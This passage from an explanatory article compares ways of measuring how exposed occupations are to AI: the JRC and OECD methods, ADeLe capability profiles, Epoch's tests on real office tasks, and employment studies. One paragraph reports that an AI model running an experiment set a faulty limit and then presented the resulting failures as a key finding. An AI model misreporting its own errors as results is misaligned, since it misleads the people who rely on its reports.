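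Adding up gaps also treats a one-level gap as equally serious in every domain, although the scales were not built to be comparable in this respect. For one job with a total gap of 2, AI may fall one level short in each of two minor domains. Another job with the same total may depend on handling objects at a level far beyond any robot, in which case the total understates how much still prevents a machine from doing the job.

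The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a prediction of automation or job loss, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Wealth Professional, however, describes the result as an immediate "displacement risk" for clerical workers.

### Measuring levels with test questions

The OECD's levels rest largely on expert judgement. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and others proposed a way to obtain them from test results. The 2021 article, which Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed had also worked on, recorded only whether a benchmark required an ability. The newer method, called ADeLe, rates every question in a benchmark by how much of each ability it demands. Experts write a rubric that describes each level with examples, and a language model applies it to thousands of questions. A simple sum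 and a difficult proof from the same benchmark would then get different levels for reasoning. Researchers can use the questions a system answers correctly to estimate the level at which it begins to fail.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied this approach to work. They began with 18 capabilities and had two language models rate 19,576 questions from 22 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. If question $j$ demands level $d_{jk}$ of capability $k$, and the system's capability is $c_k$, the system's margin is

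$$m_{jk}=c_k-d_{jk}$$

Most questions demand several capabilities, so the model has to combine the margins. Suppose a question needs language at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has 4 in language and 2 in planning. Its margins are 2 and −1. Averaging them gives 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a correct answer if no other adjustment applies. Using only the weaker margin gives 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes:

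$$z_j=\alpha-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_k e^{-m_{jk}}\Big)$$

Here $K_j$ is the number of capabilities the question requires and $\alpha$ is a constant that all systems share. The chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-z_j})$, which in the example is 41% with $\alpha=0$. A weak ability therefore lowers the result more than it would in a simple average like the JRC method's. The authors tested the rule on 20 simulated systems and recovered their capabilities fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84. But they had generated the simulated answers with the same rule, so the test can't show whether abilities combine this way in real work.

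Some capabilities were hard to rate. The two language models hardly agreed on which questions demand attention and inhibitory control, and Prunty and colleagues dropped this capability along with prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Attention and search is one of the largest sources of exposure in the JRC method. The JRC defines attention differently and used human annotators, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about scores that depend heavily on attention. Prunty and colleagues merged the other 16 capabilities into eight because many of them tend to occur in the same questions.

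Asking language models to rate tests for language models is also somewhat circular. The authors reply that the rating model only applies rubrics written by humans and isn't being assessed itself. The second point is not quite true of their own study, since Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two raters and also one of the six systems they profiled.

All six systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. They differed most visibly in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the six, scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. The good results for social cognition contrast with the OECD's level 2 for social interaction. This is partly because the OECD defines the ability more broadly, and also considers whether a system has a body and perceives people. Written tests may also overstate language models' social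 understanding, because the models may have seen similar questions in training.

On the job side, Prunty and colleagues measured how important each capability is to the work, not how much of it the work requires. They asked 410 employees in six broad fields, such as warehousing and administration, to choose their five most important work activities. For each activity, the employees imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The researchers would have preferred to rate work tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions, but most jobs have no suitable collection of tasks, and asking employees to rate everything they do would take too long.

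The suitability score is a weighted geometric mean of the system's capabilities. It can be used to compare two systems for the same activity, but not to judge whether either is good enough. The importance weights were also similar across activities, with planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory near the top for almost all of them, so the weights do less to distinguish one kind of work from another. A full version of the method would need the capability levels each occupation requires, and tests with questions at those levels. No question in this collection of tests reached level 5 on any of the eight merged capabilities, and few reached level 4, so the tests provide little evidence about the most demanding professional work.

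### Why the rankings disagree

The two JRC versions and the OECD measure differ at both ends of the chain from AI to jobs.

| | JRC, 2021 | JRC, 2026 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI input** | Research intensity of 328 benchmarks | Research intensity of 352 benchmarks | Rated levels of AI capability |
| **Abilities** | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| **Job data** | 59 tasks in 119 occupations | 108 tasks in 127 occupations | Levels required by about 900 occupations |
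| **Output** | Exposure score; higher means more exposed | Exposure from 2008 to 2024; higher means more exposed | Capability gap; lower means more exposed |
| **Most exposed** | Engineers and software developers | High-skilled occupations | Office and administrative support |

Clerical work is highly exposed in both approaches. Office clerks rank high in the JRC method because their work relies on heavily researched abilities. They top the OECD ranking because routine paperwork needs these abilities only at levels AI has already reached. The OECD finds the smallest gaps between AI's abilities and those the work requires in routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can reduce to rules.

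The JRC and OECD results differ mainly for professionals. In the JRC method, a job scores higher when it requires more of an ability that AI research focuses on heavily. In the OECD measure, a higher requirement widens the gap between what the job demands and what AI can do, which lowers exposure. Teachers are therefore among the most exposed occupations in the JRC's brief, while education has one of the largest gaps in the OECD's results. Doctors also rank fairly high in the 2021 method, but several medical specialists are among the OECD's least exposed occupations.

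Waiters, by contrast, move up the exposure ranking. They were close to the bottom in 2021 because little AI research dealt with the physical and social side of their work, but food preparation and serving has the third-smallest gap in the OECD measure. These jobs probably require modest levels of ability in most domains, so the total gap stays small even if no robot can carry plates through a crowded restaurant.

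Both results can be right for professionals. A lawyer may need the highest level of language to argue a difficult case and a much lower one to summarise documents. A single required level for the whole occupation reflects the difficult case and does not show how much of the remaining work AI could already do. According to Digital Watch, the OECD may later apply its measure to individual tasks, which would allow it to rate difficult and easier tasks separately.

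## Whether the scores describe real work and predict what happens to it

An exposure score can help predict changes at work only if AI that does well on benchmarks also does well on work tasks that need the same abilities, and if occupations with high scores then change more than others. The first condition often isn't met. Researchers have tested the second by comparing several exposure measures with what later happened to jobs, but apparently not the JRC's measure.

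### From a benchmark to a task

Ability categories work for people because human test results tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on one reading test will probably do well on another and be able to understand a long contract. Psychologists derived the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from such correlations. The correlations may be different for an AI system. If its developers trained it on material much like the test, it may do well on the test but fail on a text that a person would find no harder.

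*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why AI systems do better on benchmarks than at work. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new systems with older ones, not with people, and many benchmarks cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a system for a particular benchmark. The preference for easy grading also affects the JRC's document counts, because researchers can only mention benchmarks that exist.

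The step from abilities to tasks is also uncertain, since most tasks need several abilities at once. Tolan and colleagues' annotators linked each task to 5.3 abilities on average. If a task needs five abilities and an AI system applies each correctly 90% of the time, with independent failures, it gets the whole task right only 59% of the time, although its average over the five abilities is 90%.

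Hong and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. It could run an experiment and analyse data, but it didn't identify its own set-up as the cause of the failures. Of the 14 abilities, metacognition is the closest to what was missing here, and none of the JRC's original benchmarks required it.

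Some job requirements are not abilities. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, note that a task that looks suitable for AI may depend on physical access, or on a person who takes responsibility for serious consequences. They therefore gave the language models that rated their tasks extra information from O\*NET, such as how much responsibility an occupation carries for other people's health and safety. They also added recent news and research, and instructions to find the part of the task that takes the most time. These additions mainly changed the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. Leaving out context may therefore harm a ranking like the JRC's less than an estimate of how much work AI can do.

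Tolan and colleagues divide each occupation's ability needs by their total, which partly addresses the problem of combined abilities. But they do this for whole occupations, not for tasks, so a job with five tasks that each need a different ability can get the same weights as a job with one task that needs all five together. AI could take over some of the tasks in the first job, but it would have to master the whole combination of abilities to do the second.

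A stronger reply is that today's leading models are far more general than the specialised systems of 2021, so an advance in comprehension is more likely to help with many tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he finds that it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and notes that computer use is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

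### A comparison on real office tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

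The 17-point difference is large for two models with such similar index scores. But in an earlier round of the test, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were also close on the index, both scored 65%. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in that round, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The index alone therefore doesn't show whether models with similar benchmark results are equally good at a set of work tasks.

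This is partly because a merged index hides differences between subjects. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. The choice of work matters as much. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2.

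Epoch's test doesn't refute the JRC method, because it covers a few tasks at one employer and compares AI models, while the JRC compares occupations. The JRC also keeps its 14 abilities separate, which should preserve some differences that a merged index hides. But both methods assume that benchmark performance carries over to work, and in Epoch's test it did so unreliably.

The results also show why partial success at a task may change little. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October round if an employee had submitted it, so someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. They had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An exposure score rises gradually with research, but an employer may hand over a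 task only once the output needs little correction.

### Abilities or tasks

Another approach is to rate tasks directly rather than through the abilities they require. *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market* (Nurski and Ruer, 2024) compared ability-based scores from Felten, Raj and Seamans with a task-based score from the International Labour Organization (ILO). ILO researchers had asked the language model GPT-4 to rate how far AI could automate each task in the international classification of occupations.

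Ability-based and task-based scores can differ a lot for the same job, as they do for primary school teachers. Oral expression is the most important ability for these teachers in O\*NET, and its exposure to language models is 0.91 out of 1. Tasks that rely on it get much lower ratings, with 0.30 for instructing children and 0.15 for keeping discipline. Preparing lesson plans gets 0.60. The two scales are not directly comparable, but only the task ratings separate planning a lesson from giving it.

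Nurski and Ruer prefer tasks to abilities, mainly for practical reasons. A firm can introduce AI for writing or coding, but not for all its "deductive reasoning activities". Task ratings can also account for how abilities work together, and a list of tasks can grow when technology creates new work. They also see advantages in abilities, which are far fewer than tasks and easier to connect to what schools and training programmes teach.

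Lists of tasks also have a weakness, because they treat tasks as independent. Nurski and Ruer give the example of a data scientist who cleans a dataset before interpreting it. If AI does the cleaning, the data scientist may miss oddities in the data and interpret the results less well. A task-based score would count the cleaning as exposed but leave the score for interpretation unchanged. Rating tasks directly therefore avoids the uncertain step from abilities to tasks, but it still requires a step from separate tasks to a whole job.

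The JRC method lies between the two approaches because it describes occupations by tasks and AI by abilities. Its task data can show that teachers spend time on both planning and instruction. But if two tasks need the same abilities, the method treats them as equally exposed, even if AI can do only one of them.

### How far the measures agree

Tolan and colleagues compared their ranking with three others. They converted the other scores from the American to the international classification of occupations and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Nurski and Ruer did the same for the general AI score of Felten, Raj and Seamans and the ILO score.

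| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JRC (2021) and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) | 0.307 |
| JRC (2021) and Webb (2020) | 0.372 |
| JRC (2021) and Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) | 0.455 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021 method) and the ILO score (2023) | 0.82 |

The correlations between the JRC's scores and other measures of supposedly the same thing are low. The highest is with the method most like the JRC's own. The rankings agree well on some occupations, such as cleaners, waiters, care workers and electrotechnology engineers, but drivers score much higher in the 2018 version by Felten and colleagues. Tolan and colleagues suggest that this is because the 2018 version relied heavily on tests of perception, or because their own task data left out navigation. Converting from the American to the international occupational classification may also have lowered the correlations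 somewhat.

The 0.82 shows that an ability-based and a task-based measure can agree closely. Nurski and Ruer found similar groups exposed under both: women, younger workers and the highly educated. But the two measures differ in detail. General and keyboard clerks are the only broad occupation group in the top five of both the ILO score and the language-model version of the Felten score. Northern Europe is clearly more exposed than southern Europe according to the Felten scores, but not according to the ILO's.

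Agreement about occupations doesn't show that the links to abilities are right. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, built one measure from benchmark scores and another from AITopics, the archive that the JRC uses. The correlation between the two was only 0.24 for particular capabilities within occupations, but 0.79 for whole occupations. Deductive reasoning ranked highest in the benchmark measure and physical stamina in the archive measure, yet mathematicians were the most exposed occupation in both. The authors explain that averaging over many capabilities smooths out the differences. Both measures also weight capabilities by the same O\*NET importance ratings, which pushes the occupation scores closer together.

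Mouchel and colleagues show that even a single measure can give different answers depending on one choice. They had seven language models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, following the 2023 method of Eloundou and colleagues. A task counts fully if an AI system could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It gets partial credit, $\delta$, if this would require additional software, access to a firm's systems or the ability to process images. The exposure of an occupation is then

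$$\varepsilon=s_1+\delta s_2$$

where $s_1$ is the share of working time spent on fully exposed tasks and $s_2$ the share spent on tasks that get partial credit. Suppose these shares are 30% and 40%. With no partial credit, the occupation's exposure is 0.3. With half credit, which Eloundou and colleagues chose, it is 0.5, and with full credit it is 0.7. An analyst who calls any occupation above 0.4 exposed would include it in the last two cases but not in the first.

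This choice reverses one of the study's main comparisons. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted one version of the new index to match actual use of Claude. That version counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores with half credit, but more with no partial credit. No data can settle the right value of $\delta$, because it expresses how much an unrealised possibility should count today. The adjustment to actual use also moves exposure towards better-paid occupations. That shift may partly reflect who uses Claude, and only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had any recorded use.

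### How the requirements of exposed jobs have changed

Cantarella and colleagues also looked at what happened to exposed jobs. They used O\*NET data from 2011 to 2025 on about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge, which they call capabilities, for each occupation. They multiplied the level of each capability a job requires by its importance in that job, and calculated how much the result changed over the period.

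One measure of exposure links 383 benchmarks, with scores from 2023 to 2025, to capabilities by comparing the wording of their descriptions. Some of these links are strange, such as one between a test of Python and Java programming and the ability to recognise speech. A second measure counts the AITopics documents related to each capability.

Within occupations, the requirement rose more for capabilities that were more exposed. An increase of 0.25 in exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a rise in the requirement of about 0.5 percentage points using benchmark scores and 0.44 using document counts. Across occupations, the same increase in exposure was associated with a fall in an occupation's combined requirements of about 3.5 percentage points using benchmark scores and 6.5 using document counts.

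A job can need more of its most exposed capability even as the total across all its capabilities falls. Suppose a job requires reasoning, its most exposed capability, at 60 and three others at 40 each. If reasoning rises to 61 and the others fall to 38 each, the total drops from 180 to 175. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that exposed jobs are becoming more specialised and need a narrower range of capabilities. But a lower total could also mean that a job needs slightly less of every capability, so the total doesn't directly measure breadth.

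The rise within occupations is the less secure of the two findings. For changes in the required level alone, not multiplied by importance, the effect for benchmark scores was less than half as large and only marginally significant. The effect for document counts almost disappeared. The changes in jobs cover 14 years, but the benchmark scores cover only the last three, so part of the pattern may come from older trends, such as the spread of ordinary office software. An additional analysis based on what jobs required before the recent advances in AI gave somewhat larger effects, but it can't rule out that the jobs now exposed to AI were already changing for other reasons.

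If the pattern is real, it affects any method that holds job requirements fixed. Suppose an occupation relies equally on two abilities with research intensities of 0.20 and 0.05, giving it a JRC score of 0.125. If AI makes the first ability more central to the job and the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 0.14 without any new research. A ranking based on old surveys would miss this. In the OECD measure, a higher required level would instead make the job look less exposed. The changes that Cantarella and colleagues found are small for a period of 14 years, so fixed requirements may introduce little error over a few years, though they would introduce more if AI began to change jobs faster.

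### Employment and wages

When Tolan and colleagues published their ranking in 2021, few employers used AI, so there was little to compare it with. They considered checking it against new job titles, research spending or patents, but each had problems. New job titles, for instance, can also result from regulation or social convention. To draw conclusions about the labour market, they had to assume that AI would spread most in the occupations with the highest exposure. They acknowledged that adoption also depends on wages, the cost of AI, how firms reorganise work and whether demand grows.

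Later research on employment has mostly used other scores. Nurski and Ruer used the Felten and ILO scores to divide European occupations into three groups by exposure, and followed each group's share of employment from 2016 to 2022. The most exposed group's share grew slightly, and the other two shrank. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so the generative AI that the scores are meant to capture can't have caused these changes. They more likely continue the long shift towards office and professional work.

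Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues used the Brynjolfsson, Webb and Felten scores to study American job advertisements posted before generative AI spread. Workplaces with more exposed jobs advertised more AI positions and reduced other hiring, but the researchers could not detect an effect on total employment or wages in exposed occupations. In 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Felten index and found no sign that the most exposed American workers were losing their jobs faster than others.

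Older predictions of automation are a similar reason for caution. Nurski and Ruer cite an OECD study by Georgieff and Milanez (2021) of jobs that had been at high risk of automation ten years earlier. Employment in these jobs had grown more slowly than elsewhere, but it had not fallen overall.

Studies of particular kinds of work find clearer effects. In research that Nurski and Ruer review, Hui and colleagues (2023) found that after the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in heavily affected occupations such as writing got 2% fewer jobs a month on the platform Upwork and earned 5.2% less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found that customer service agents at a software firm resolved 13.8% more chats per hour with an AI assistant, and that less experienced agents gained the most. Both groups work mainly with language and would probably count as highly exposed, so a score that measures only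 exposure can't show that one lost income while the other became more productive.

The results also depend on how researchers decide which jobs are exposed. Demirci and colleagues (2023) found that weekly advertisements for freelance work they considered prone to automation fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out. They grouped data entry with manual work rather than with the automation-prone jobs, although it is among the most exposed occupations on the OECD measure.

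None of these studies tests the JRC score, and no published study seems to have followed the occupations in the 2021 ranking to see whether the most exposed changed more. Such a study would need data on AI use and task changes as well as employment and wages, because the work in an occupation can change a great deal while the number of people doing it stays the same. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from other trends in well-paid office work, since the JRC's most exposed occupations tend to be well paid.
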